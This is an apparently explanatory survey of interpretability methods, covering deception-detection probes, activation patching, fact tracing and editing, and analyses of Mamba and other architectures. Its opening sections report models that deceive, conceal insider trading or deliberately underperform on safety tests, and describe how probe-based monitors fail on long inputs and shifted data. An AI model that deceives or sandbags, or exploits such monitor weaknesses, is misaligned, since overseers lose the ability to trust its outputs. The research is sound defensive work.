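Detecting a model that deceives its users is harder than detecting a harmful request, because the deceptive words may look innocent. Detectors are usually evaluated by their AUC, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms as the detection threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the deceptive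 response scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had a chat model state the same facts twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. They left out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. The probe's AUC was above 0.96 on scenarios in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught at least 95% of the deceptive responses.

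Those figures look worse for a monitor in daily use, where deception is presumably rare. If 1,000 of a million responses are deceptive, the probe catches 950 of them but also flags 9,990 honest ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged responses is deceptive. That might be good enough for a first stage, since it leaves about 11,000 responses to check instead of a million.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used the same recipe on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller chat model, and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. The mean AUC was 0.689. On deliberate underperformance it was 0.518, about as good as guessing. The model and responses were not the same as in the 2025 study, so the difference in scores has several possible causes, but the recipe clearly does not guarantee a high score.

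They then wrote 57 other pairs of instructions, some of which targeted a specific kind of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. The pair that did best on a small validation sample raised the mean AUC to 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best targeted pair separately for each test set raised it to 0.797, a gain of 0.108. The gains varied widely, as five of the ten sets show.

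| Test set | General probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone of a falsehood in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Standing by an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The figure of 0.797 is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the winner for each set by its results on that same set, and the best of many candidates will look good partly by luck. Two checks suggest that luck is not the whole explanation. The probe that did best on one half of a set was also the best of the 16 on the other half in 45% of cases, against 6% by chance. On artificial test sets, each built around one type of deception, the probe for that type beat the general probe in 12 of 16 cases. That probe ranked among the top three in only 8 cases,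 though, so the match between probe and type is loose. The scores of many probes were also strongly correlated, which suggests that the 16 types correspond to far fewer directions in the activations.

Across 2,000 probes with varied settings, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the layer, the facts and the selection of tokens accounted for very little. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. A simpler explanation is also possible, since the instruction is the only difference between the two training classes and so must determine what the probe learns, whether or not that amounts to intention.

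### Spurious correlation and changed inputs

A probe learns whatever features separate its training examples, and there may be more than one. Suppose one direction in the activations, h₁, encodes deception and another, h₂, encodes fictional style, and every deceptive training example is also role-play. If the style signal is stronger, the deceptive examples might sit at (1, 3) and the honest ones at (0, 0). A linear probe with a penalty on large weights points along the line between them, so its score is proportional to h₁ + 3h₂. On that scale, an honest short story at (0, 3) scores 9, while a lie in a plain business report at (1, 0) scores 1. Neither the training data nor test data from the same source would reveal the problem.

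Real deception probes behave similarly. The general probe of Natarajan and colleagues flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model instructed to protect Boeing's reputation, perhaps because honesty was out of character in that role. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had found that a probe trained to recognise true and false statements failed on negated versions of statements from its own training set.

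Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether such failures occur because the activations lack the necessary information. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and tested it on three other deception datasets. The AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those sets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even though they used only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations vary most. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction.

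They then used a search to choose among the 100 directions, with labelled examples from the new sets, while still fitting the probe's weights on role-playing alone. On the two harder sets, probes using an average of 14 or 15 directions came close to the directly trained probes. Labelled examples of the feared deception are usually unavailable, so Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting directions without them. A language model read the role-playing examples at the two ends of each direction and judged whether the contrast between them would hold elsewhere. The 19 directions it rated highest raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance. All these results come from one layer of one model and one training set.

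Inputs can also change in length. Suppose a probe averages its score over all tokens, and 20 tokens of a harmful request score +5 while every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 0.2 and the probe flags the prompt. In a 10,000-token document, the same request gives an average of −0.99, and the probe misses it.

In 2026, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini, Google's language model. Probes that worked on short inputs failed on long ones. Probes that used the largest scores instead of an average did better on long inputs, but the team also had to train on varied inputs before the probes worked on conversations with many turns and on prompts written to evade safeguards. Pairing probes with a language model as a second check gave the best accuracy for the computation used, and Google has used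 probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini.

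## Causal intervention, from mediation analysis to activation patching (2001 to 2026)

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe reads from its activations by overwriting those activations and observing the output. Ablation inserts an uninformative value, so it mostly shows whether the output gets worse. Causal intervention inserts a value with a specific meaning, usually one the network computed for another input, so researchers can predict what the new answer should be. The reasoning behind causal intervention comes from medical statistics.

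### Direct and indirect effects

A drug may act on a disease but also give patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable through which part of the drug's effect passes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl used this example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) to define the drug's direct and indirect effects in a way that still works when the drug and the aspirin interact. James Robins and Sander Greenland had defined the same decomposition in 1992, as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) points out. Robins and Greenland called the effects "pure", and Pearl renamed them "natural".

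A made-up example illustrates the definitions. Let X be 1 for a patient who gets the drug and 0 otherwise. The patient takes Z = 1 + 2X aspirin tablets, and the recovery score is Y = 3X + 2Z + XZ. Without the drug, Z is 1 and Y is 2. With the drug, Z is 3 and Y is 12, so the total effect is 10.

The natural direct effect is the change in Y when the patient gets the drug but keeps taking the one tablet he would have taken without it. Y rises from 2 to 6, an effect of 4. The natural indirect effect is the change in Y when the patient gets no drug but takes the three tablets he would have taken with it. Y again rises from 2 to 6, also an effect of 4. The two add up to 8, which is 2 less than the total effect, because the term XZ contributes its last 2 points only when both variables change.

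Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. If a treated patient stops the drug but keeps taking three tablets, Y falls from 12 to 6, so the direct effect of the reverse change is −6. With an indirect effect of 4, the total effect is 4 − (−6) = 10. Without the XZ term, the direct and indirect effects would sum to the total effect.

Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug helps this patient, but its natural direct effect is zero because it does nothing without the aspirin. Its natural indirect effect is also zero if aspirin does nothing without the drug. Measuring each path separately would therefore miss the whole effect.

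These quantities are hard to measure in medicine. Nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated, so statisticians need extra assumptions, which are controversial in the health sciences. This obstacle doesn't arise in neural networks, because a researcher can rerun the same input with any change and read or overwrite every value inside the network.

### Verb agreement in an LSTM, 2018

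Researchers edited the internal states of language models before they used the terms of mediation analysis. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a two-layer LSTM language model on sentences such as "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", where several words separate the subject from the verb. They trained probes to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. When the model preferred the wrong verb, the probes were often already wrong right after the subject, so the researchers edited the model's internal states at that point.

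They stopped the LSTM after the subject and ran probes on the hidden state and memory cell of both layers. They then computed the gradient of each probe's error with respect to the activations and moved the activations a small step against it. Ordinary training updates the weights this way, but here the weights stayed fixed. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

The example probe from the previous section scored the activation (2, −1) at 0.82, which we treat here as the probability that the verb is plural. If the correct verb is singular, a step of size 0.5 against the gradient of the usual classification loss moves the activation to about (1.39, −1.20) and lowers the probability to 0.62.

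The LSTM's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on 41 natural sentences (a gain of 3 sentences) and from 70.7% to 75.6% on 369 versions with the content words replaced at random (a gain of 18). The model's general word predictions hardly changed. The experiment provided evidence that the LSTM relies on some of what the probes read. It did not produce a better language model, because each correction used the right answer, which nobody has when the model is in use.

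### Gender bias in GPT-2, 2020

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied Pearl's definitions to transformers. A one-word change in the prompt corresponds to the drug, a neuron or attention head to the aspirin, and the model's prediction to the patient's recovery.

In an example from Vig et al. (2020), a language model given "The nurse said that" assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to its value for "man". To measure the direct effect, they used "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

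They tested neurons on 2,873 prompts built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. They tested attention heads on sentences where the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. They repeated the measurements on a GPT-2 small with random weights, a control that many studies omit. On the profession prompts, the average total effect was 0.12 in the random model and 112 in the trained one, so the bias came from training. On the pronoun sentences the difference was much smaller, with 0.07 in the random model and 0.25 in the trained one.

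The neurons' individual effects in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another. Part of the gap could come from measuring bias as a ratio. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.5, their individual effects of 0.5 would add up to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 58, an effect of 57. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures, so the ratio is probably not the whole explanation.

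The GPT-2 results for attention heads also appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text in order. Agreement was mixed in BERT and two similar models, which fill in blanks, and depended partly on how the researchers scored the answers. The neuron results were more specific to GPT-2, where the effects were strongest in the word embeddings and dropped sharply in the next layers. None of the five other models showed quite that pattern.

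### Interchange interventions, 2021

An indirect effect measures how much a part of a network matters, but not what the part represents. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested hypotheses about the algorithm a network follows. Suppose a network adds x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it computes x + y at some location L before adding z. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at L with the one from (4, 5, 6). If L holds x + y, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention. If the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every such swap, it is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler model with the same cause-and-effect structure.

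To show how this differs from probing, they built a network with three hidden units, which compute x + y, x + y + z and z. The output copies only the second unit. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, but swapping that unit's value never changes the output.

They then compared BERT with a bidirectional LSTM on a test of logic. Given two sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", the model must predict whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BERT scored 88.5% and the LSTM 46.3%. They hypothesized that a successful model computes how matching phrases in the two sentences relate, then combines these relations into an answer.

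For each step of this algorithm and each candidate location, the researchers swapped activations between all million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. No location gave the predicted answer for every swap, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which all swaps did. For almost every step, this group was sizeable in BERT and much smaller in the LSTM. Probes had found the relation between two phrases at nearly every location in BERT, but the swaps identified only a few.

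Two features of the experiment made the hypothesis easier to support. The researchers chose each group after seeing the results, so the group's size measures partial agreement with the hypothesis, which is a weaker test than predicting the results of swaps on new examples. The training data also included labelled pairs of phrases for the intermediate steps, and BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5% without them. Training may have taught BERT the steps that the researchers later found with swaps.

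*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) deliberately trains a network so that swapping activations has the effects that a chosen algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the theory to variables spread over many units. To intervene on such a variable, the researcher applies a reversible map to the activation, swaps one of the new coordinates, and applies the inverse map.

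### Activation patching step by step

In work on language models, swapping activations between runs is usually called activation patching. The basic version needs only two inputs with different answers, not a hypothesis about the model's algorithm.

1. Choose a clean input and an altered one that differs from it in a controlled way, such as a single name.
2. Run the model on both, store the activations, and record a score. A common choice is the logit of the clean input's answer minus the logit of the altered input's answer.
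3. Run the altered input again, but replace one activation with the stored one from the clean run and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Record the new score and calculate how much of the difference the patch has recovered.
5. Repeat for every location of interest.

Suppose the clean input is the earlier sentence in which Mary gives the apple to John. In the altered sentence John gives the apple, so the answer is "Mary". The score, which is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", is 4 on the clean input and −1 on the altered one. If patching one attention head raises the altered score to 3, the recovery is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean score.

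Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the altered run into the clean one, which is the resample ablation described earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the first direction denoising. Denoising tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it.

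In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head passes on the information that the first word was "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines this with "Peace". Noising finds the embeddings of the two words, the head and the neuron, since the answer depends on each. Denoising finds only the neuron and misses the steps that lead to it. Restoring the head does not help, because the neuron still lacks "Peace".

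Redundant parts give the opposite result. Noising one of two interchangeable heads, like ablating it, changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. In the aspirin example, giving an untreated patient the treated patient's aspirin raises the score by 4, and giving a treated patient the untreated patient's aspirin lowers it by 6. The two numbers differ because the rest of the system differs between the two patients, and neither is the "true" importance of the aspirin.

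*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common practice of patching a set of parts, finding that a behaviour changes, and calling the set the mechanism behind it. The experiment shows only that the set is one sufficient way to control the behaviour, and other parts may work just as well. Patching in both directions partly addresses this problem. But a claim that a part is necessary is about what the model would have done on a particular input without it, so the claim depends on what the researcher holds fixed.

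An attention head's output usually feeds into many later parts of the model. Path patching replaces that output only in the input to one of those parts, which measures the effect along a single route. Pearl's 2001 paper defined such path-specific effects, though he noted that they are even harder to estimate from medical data than ordinary direct and indirect effects.

Patching takes one run per location, so testing every location in a large model takes many runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, instead estimates each result by multiplying the difference between the clean and altered activations by the gradient of the score. If an activation is 0 on the altered input and 2 on the clean one, and the gradient is 1.5, the estimated gain is 3. Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, which also replaced an experiment with a calculation, attribution patching ignores curvature, so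 the estimate can be wrong when the score does not change in proportion to the activation.

### Tracing and editing facts, 2022 and 2023

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for where a language model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of each prompt's subject, here "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they restored one internal state at a time, a procedure they called causal tracing.

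Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt helped, as expected, because the model's answer comes from those states. Unexpectedly, restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject also helped. Restoring the single state at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. At the same token, restoring the output of a feedforward layer recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention layer. When Meng and colleagues froze the feedforward layers in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers had no effect, so the recovery must have passed through the feedforward layers above them. They proposed that the middle feedforward layers look up facts about the subject.

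Their test was to rewrite a fact there. Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W of a feedforward layer as a table that returns a value for each key. The key k is the layer's internal activation for the subject, and the value v is an output that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. The edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

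Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, the same kind of matrix GPTQ uses as its Hessian. Using C makes the edit change the outputs for those keys as little as possible.

On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, but only 47.2% on paraphrases of the same facts. Inserting a fact is therefore easy, so a successful edit is little evidence of where the old fact was stored. Better evidence for the hypothesis was that edits worked best, on average, around the layers and the token that tracing had identified.

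*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, checked this fact by fact and found that the tracing result for a fact gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The choice of layer predicted editing success far better. They also tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely, and only one showed some relationship. Averaging over facts can hide such a mismatch. If tracing peaks at layer 10 for half the facts and layer 20 for the other half, while edits always work best at layer 15, both averages are layer 15 even though tracing pointed to the wrong layer for every fact.

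Hase and colleagues point out that many studies had checked a location by editing it and seeing the behaviour change. This does not show that the location is necessary or the best one to edit. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle feedforward layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 15 shows only that layer 15 can store a fact. Tracing measures which states carry information when the model answers, while editing measures where a weight change can override the answer. These locations can differ in a network whose layers all add to the same running sum. The tracing results may well be right, but they are a poor guide to where to edit.

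### Dormant pathways and unrestricted maps, 2023 to 2025

Patching a whole activation is imprecise when the activation encodes many properties, so researchers also patch subspaces, replacing only the component along one or a few directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that subspace patching can produce the predicted answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

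The smallest example has three hidden units, which hold x, 0 and x for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

The network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) on x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) on x = 5. We patch the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch spreads this difference equally over the first two units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the direction stored x, but the third unit, which carries x to the output, is unchanged. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit a dormant parallel pathway. Patching the first or the second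 unit alone would have had no effect on the output.

They found such cases in language models too, and argued that these cases could help explain the disagreement about facts. An edit like ROME's resembles a subspace patch, so it may succeed by activating a pathway that did not carry the fact before. They do not reject subspace patching, but they ask for additional evidence that the patched direction is the one the model uses.

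Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since some intuitively correct explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation. In a real network, information usually spreads over many units, and some of these may contribute nothing by themselves. But whatever one calls the three-unit example, it still shows that a perfect patching result does not by itself identify the units that produce the normal answer.

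*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raised a more general problem with the reversible maps that translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. Suppose a layer holds the inputs (x, y, z), and a researcher wants to know whether it has computed x + y. The map (x, y, z) → (x + y, y, z) is reversible. It turns (1, 2, 3) into (3, 2, 3). Replacing the first coordinate with 9, the value from (4, 5, 6), and mapping back gives (7, 2, 3), and the network answers 12. The layer passes the test although it has added nothing, because the map did the addition.

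A linear map can add only a little computation of this kind. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, flexible maps reached 100% agreement on the Mary-and-John task with language models that had random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the agreement came from the maps.

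Most researchers use linear maps, which rules out this result but assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be without this assumption. Researchers who use probes must also decide how complicated a probe may be, because a flexible probe can learn the task itself. Swapping whole activations, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2021, needs no map, but it works only when a variable doesn't share its location with other variables.

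### Patching in 2026

Researchers have extended patching to other kinds of model, and have used it to trace facts in Mamba. They have also become more explicit about what other evidence a claim needs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler circuit should preserve it, and the effect should hold on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. Patching unrelated states provides a control. Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims.

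The choice of input pair remains a weak point. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, applies patching to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models are trained on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, so the library uses these pairs as the clean and altered inputs. But two answers to the same question can differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, unlike two sentences that differ in a single name. They also rarely have the same number of tokens, and the library copies activations position by position over the length they share. The tenth token of one answer then receives the activation from the tenth token of the other, even if the two tokens are unrelated.

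## The methods on models that are not standard transformers (2024 to 2026)

Researchers had settled most of the procedures for analysing language models by the end of 2023. The state-space model Mamba appeared that December. Experiments on Mamba and other new designs are a fair test of these procedures, because nobody could have fitted them to those models. The experiments can also show which findings about transformers hold for other architectures.

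### Steering, lenses and probes in Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated three experiments from transformer research on Mamba and on RWKV, a recurrent language model that uses a simplified, linear form of attention. Both models carry a fixed-size state from token to token. The paper compares them with two transformers, Llama 2 and BTLM, the latter of which matches Mamba in size and training text.

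The first experiment tested steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream as it runs. Paulo and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as flattery or a wish to survive. They averaged the activations at the answer letter separately for the answers that showed the behaviour and for the opposite answers, then subtracted the second average from the first. They multiplied this difference by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added the result to the residual stream while the model answered new questions.

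With about 3 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of the chosen behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Both figures come from the best layer for each multiplier, so they overstate the effect at a layer chosen in advance. Flattery hardly changed in either model. With 7 billion parameters, RWKV responded less to steering than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but its response varied less from layer to layer.

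Paulo and colleagues expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers, so they also tried adding the difference between average states to the state. This steered both models. Adding the activation vector as well usually had a slightly larger effect than using either alone, but a smaller one than their separate effects combined, perhaps because changing the activations already alters the state. In RWKV, one addition to the state just before the answer was enough to make the model tell a story in French. The state offers an extra place to intervene, but there is little evidence that recurrent models are easier to steer overall.

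The second experiment tested two methods for reading predictions from the middle layers. The logit lens, from 2020, applies the model's final step directly to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and an offset, trained separately for each layer, to make the result resemble the model's final prediction. Both need only a residual stream that each layer adds to, which Mamba and RWKV have. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth.

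The logit lens was much worse in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV's. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so a lens on an early layer mostly returns the token the model has just read. This design choice is unrelated to the state, and a transformer with a shared matrix could have the same problem.

For the third experiment, they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven sets of questions, from sentiment to arithmetic, to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They then trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes gave the correct answer to hard questions with "Bob", which the model had learned to answer wrongly. The best probe had an average AUC of 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM.

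The scores behind these averages vary widely between tasks. In Mamba, the best probe scored 0.98 on sentiment but about 0.5, no better than guessing, on modular addition and squaring. On modular addition, the fine-tuned model itself scored only 0.59 on hard questions with "Alice", so the probes had little knowledge to recover. A second detector, which flagged prompts whose probe scores looked unusual, did slightly worse in Mamba than in BTLM for every kind of probe.

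### Facts in Mamba

Paulo and colleagues did not study circuits, but *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) came closer. It repeated in Mamba the tracing and editing of facts that Meng and colleagues had done in GPT-2, and compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of the same size (2.8 billion weights).

A Mamba layer has no attention heads or feedforward blocks to patch. It splits its input into two paths. The first passes through a short convolution and the state-space update, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and produces s. The second produces a gate, g, that depends only on the current token's activation. The layer multiplies s and g element by element and writes W_o(s ⊗ g) to the residual stream, where W_o is a weight matrix.

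Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the subject of a prompt, for example Michael Jordan with Pelé, and then restored one internal state at a time from the original run. Meng and colleagues had used random noise instead, which can put the model into states it never reaches on real text. Over 400 facts, restoring the residual stream helped most at the last subject token in the early and middle layers and at the last prompt token in the late layers. GPT models show the same pattern.

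The parts responsible for recalling facts matched less closely between Mamba and transformers. The output of Mamba's state-space path mattered only at the end of the prompt, as attention does in GPT models. But Mamba had no equivalent of transformers' feedforward layers, which matter mainly at the subject. So the general finding about where facts become available held in Mamba, but the more specific claim that feedforward layers look them up has no direct counterpart there.

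Sen Sharma and colleagues then applied ROME, which inserts a fact by changing one weight matrix, to three matrices in each layer. Editing any of them worked well over a range of early and middle layers, and W_o gave the best results. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly in some middle layers, although tracing alone could have suggested editing there because the gate's small effect is concentrated at the subject. As in transformers, tracing is an imperfect guide to where to edit.

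Attention knock-out was harder to adapt. In a transformer, a researcher can block information from passing from one position to another by setting one attention weight to zero. Mamba mixes earlier tokens in its state, so Sen Sharma and colleagues could only block a token's information from all later positions at once, by replacing the token's input to the state-space path with an average. Doing this in the early and middle layers to the tokens that specify the relation, such as "professionally played", lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Because the intervention also changes every position between the blocked token and the answer, it cannot show which position needed the information.

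They suggest that models look up facts at the end of the subject because text is processed from left to right, and that is the first point where the subject can be identified. The agreement between Mamba and Pythia fits this explanation, but two designs trained on similar text can also agree for other reasons.

In 2024, Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso analysed a smaller Mamba model on the Mary-and-John task. They found a bottleneck at the 39th layer, where the convolution moved each name one position forward before the state stored it. GPT-2 small solves the task with attention heads spread over many layers. The same procedure gave usable results in both models, but the circuits it found had little in common.

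### Attention maps for a model without attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to compute something like attention weights for Mamba. The state follows hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢuᵢ and the output is yᵢ = Cᵢhᵢ. Substituting each state into the next makes the output a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, in which the weight of input j on output i is

αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ

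Suppose the state is a single number, every B is 1, A₂ = 0.5, A₃ = 0.8 and C₃ = 2. The third output then gives token 1 a weight of 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, token 2 a weight of 1.6 and token 3 a weight of 2. Unlike attention weights in a transformer, these weights do not add up to 1, and they can be negative. A Mamba layer also produces roughly a thousand times as many matrices of such weights as a transformer layer, so Ali and colleagues average over them.

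The formula is exact, but it can mislead because in Mamba A₂ depends on token 2. If another word in that position made A₂ zero, the state would retain nothing from token 1, and token 1's weight would fall from 0.8 to 0. Token 2 therefore controls how much token 1 counts, but the map does not attribute this effect to token 2.

Ali and colleagues tested the maps on image classifiers by comparing them with the true outlines of objects. The averaged raw maps labelled 67.6% of pixels correctly in Mamba and 59.7% in a transformer. With a method that also uses gradients, the transformer scored 79.3% and Mamba 74.7%. When they blacked out the least relevant pixels first, the transformer kept more of its accuracy under all three methods. They suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, in which case the results of this test depend on the model as well as the map.

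*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the approach to RWKV and to Griffin, a hybrid that combines recurrent layers with attention over nearby tokens. The resulting plots resemble those of transformer attention, but they show only the rescaled magnitudes of the weights, not their signs, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the models work alike.

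In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. The method passes the model's output score back through the layers until every input token has a share. The shares should add up to the score, a property called conservation. The researchers started from a basic version, equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, and found three places in Mamba where conservation fails.

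The repair for the multiplication by the gate is the easiest to follow. If one path gives 2x and the other 3x, the output is 6x², which is 6 at x = 1. The gradient is 12, so the input receives a relevance of 12, twice the output. Treating half of the output as a constant reduces the relevance to 6. Of the other two repairs, one treats A, B and C as constants, and the other does the same for the factor by which the activation function multiplies its input.

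Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the results by removing parts of the input in order of relevance and comparing the effects of removing the least relevant parts first and the most relevant parts first. A higher score means that the ranking better reflects what the model uses. On photographs, their method scored 4.72, a direct transfer of the transformer version 2.55, and the basic version −0.02, about the same as a random ranking. Leaving out the repair for A, B and C lowered the score to 0.14, while leaving out either of the other two repairs lowered it by at most 0.7. All the versions ran without errors and gave every image patch a relevance value, so only a test like this could reveal which ones were wrong.

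### Multiplying activations in state-space models, 2026

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used steering to try to improve state-space models. They summarised each layer's hidden states with attention-like maps, looked for a layer that seemed to restrict the flow of information, and multiplied selected activations there by 5 or 2. They chose the settings on general text, without tuning for any task. Performance rose by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

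In a Mamba model with 130 million weights, Mohan and colleagues kept 668 of 768 activations, though they describe the selected activations as a small set of subspaces. A random choice of 668 would share about 581 with theirs, so the gain is weak evidence that they found the right ones. The gain may come mostly from amplifying one layer.

They also report that disturbing such subspaces raised Mamba's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by 394.1% on factual prompts. That figure is for one of the nine relations in their table, and the average over all nine is about 198%. As a further check, they trained a modified Mamba from scratch, and it did better on long texts. Because it combines seven changes, this result cannot confirm the diagnosis of any single problem.

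### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large feedforward block of a transformer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert and runs only the few with the highest scores. The number of experts per layer ranges from 8 to 256 or more. The design is now common among the largest language models.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert runs on only some tokens, which complicates both ablation and probing. If removing an expert raises the loss by 1.0 on the 2% of tokens that use it, the average increase over all tokens is only 0.02, and the expert looks unimportant. An experimenter must also decide whether to set the expert's output to zero or to stop the router from choosing it, in which case another expert takes its place. An expert has no activations to probe for most tokens, so it is simpler to probe the residual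 stream, which has a value for every token.

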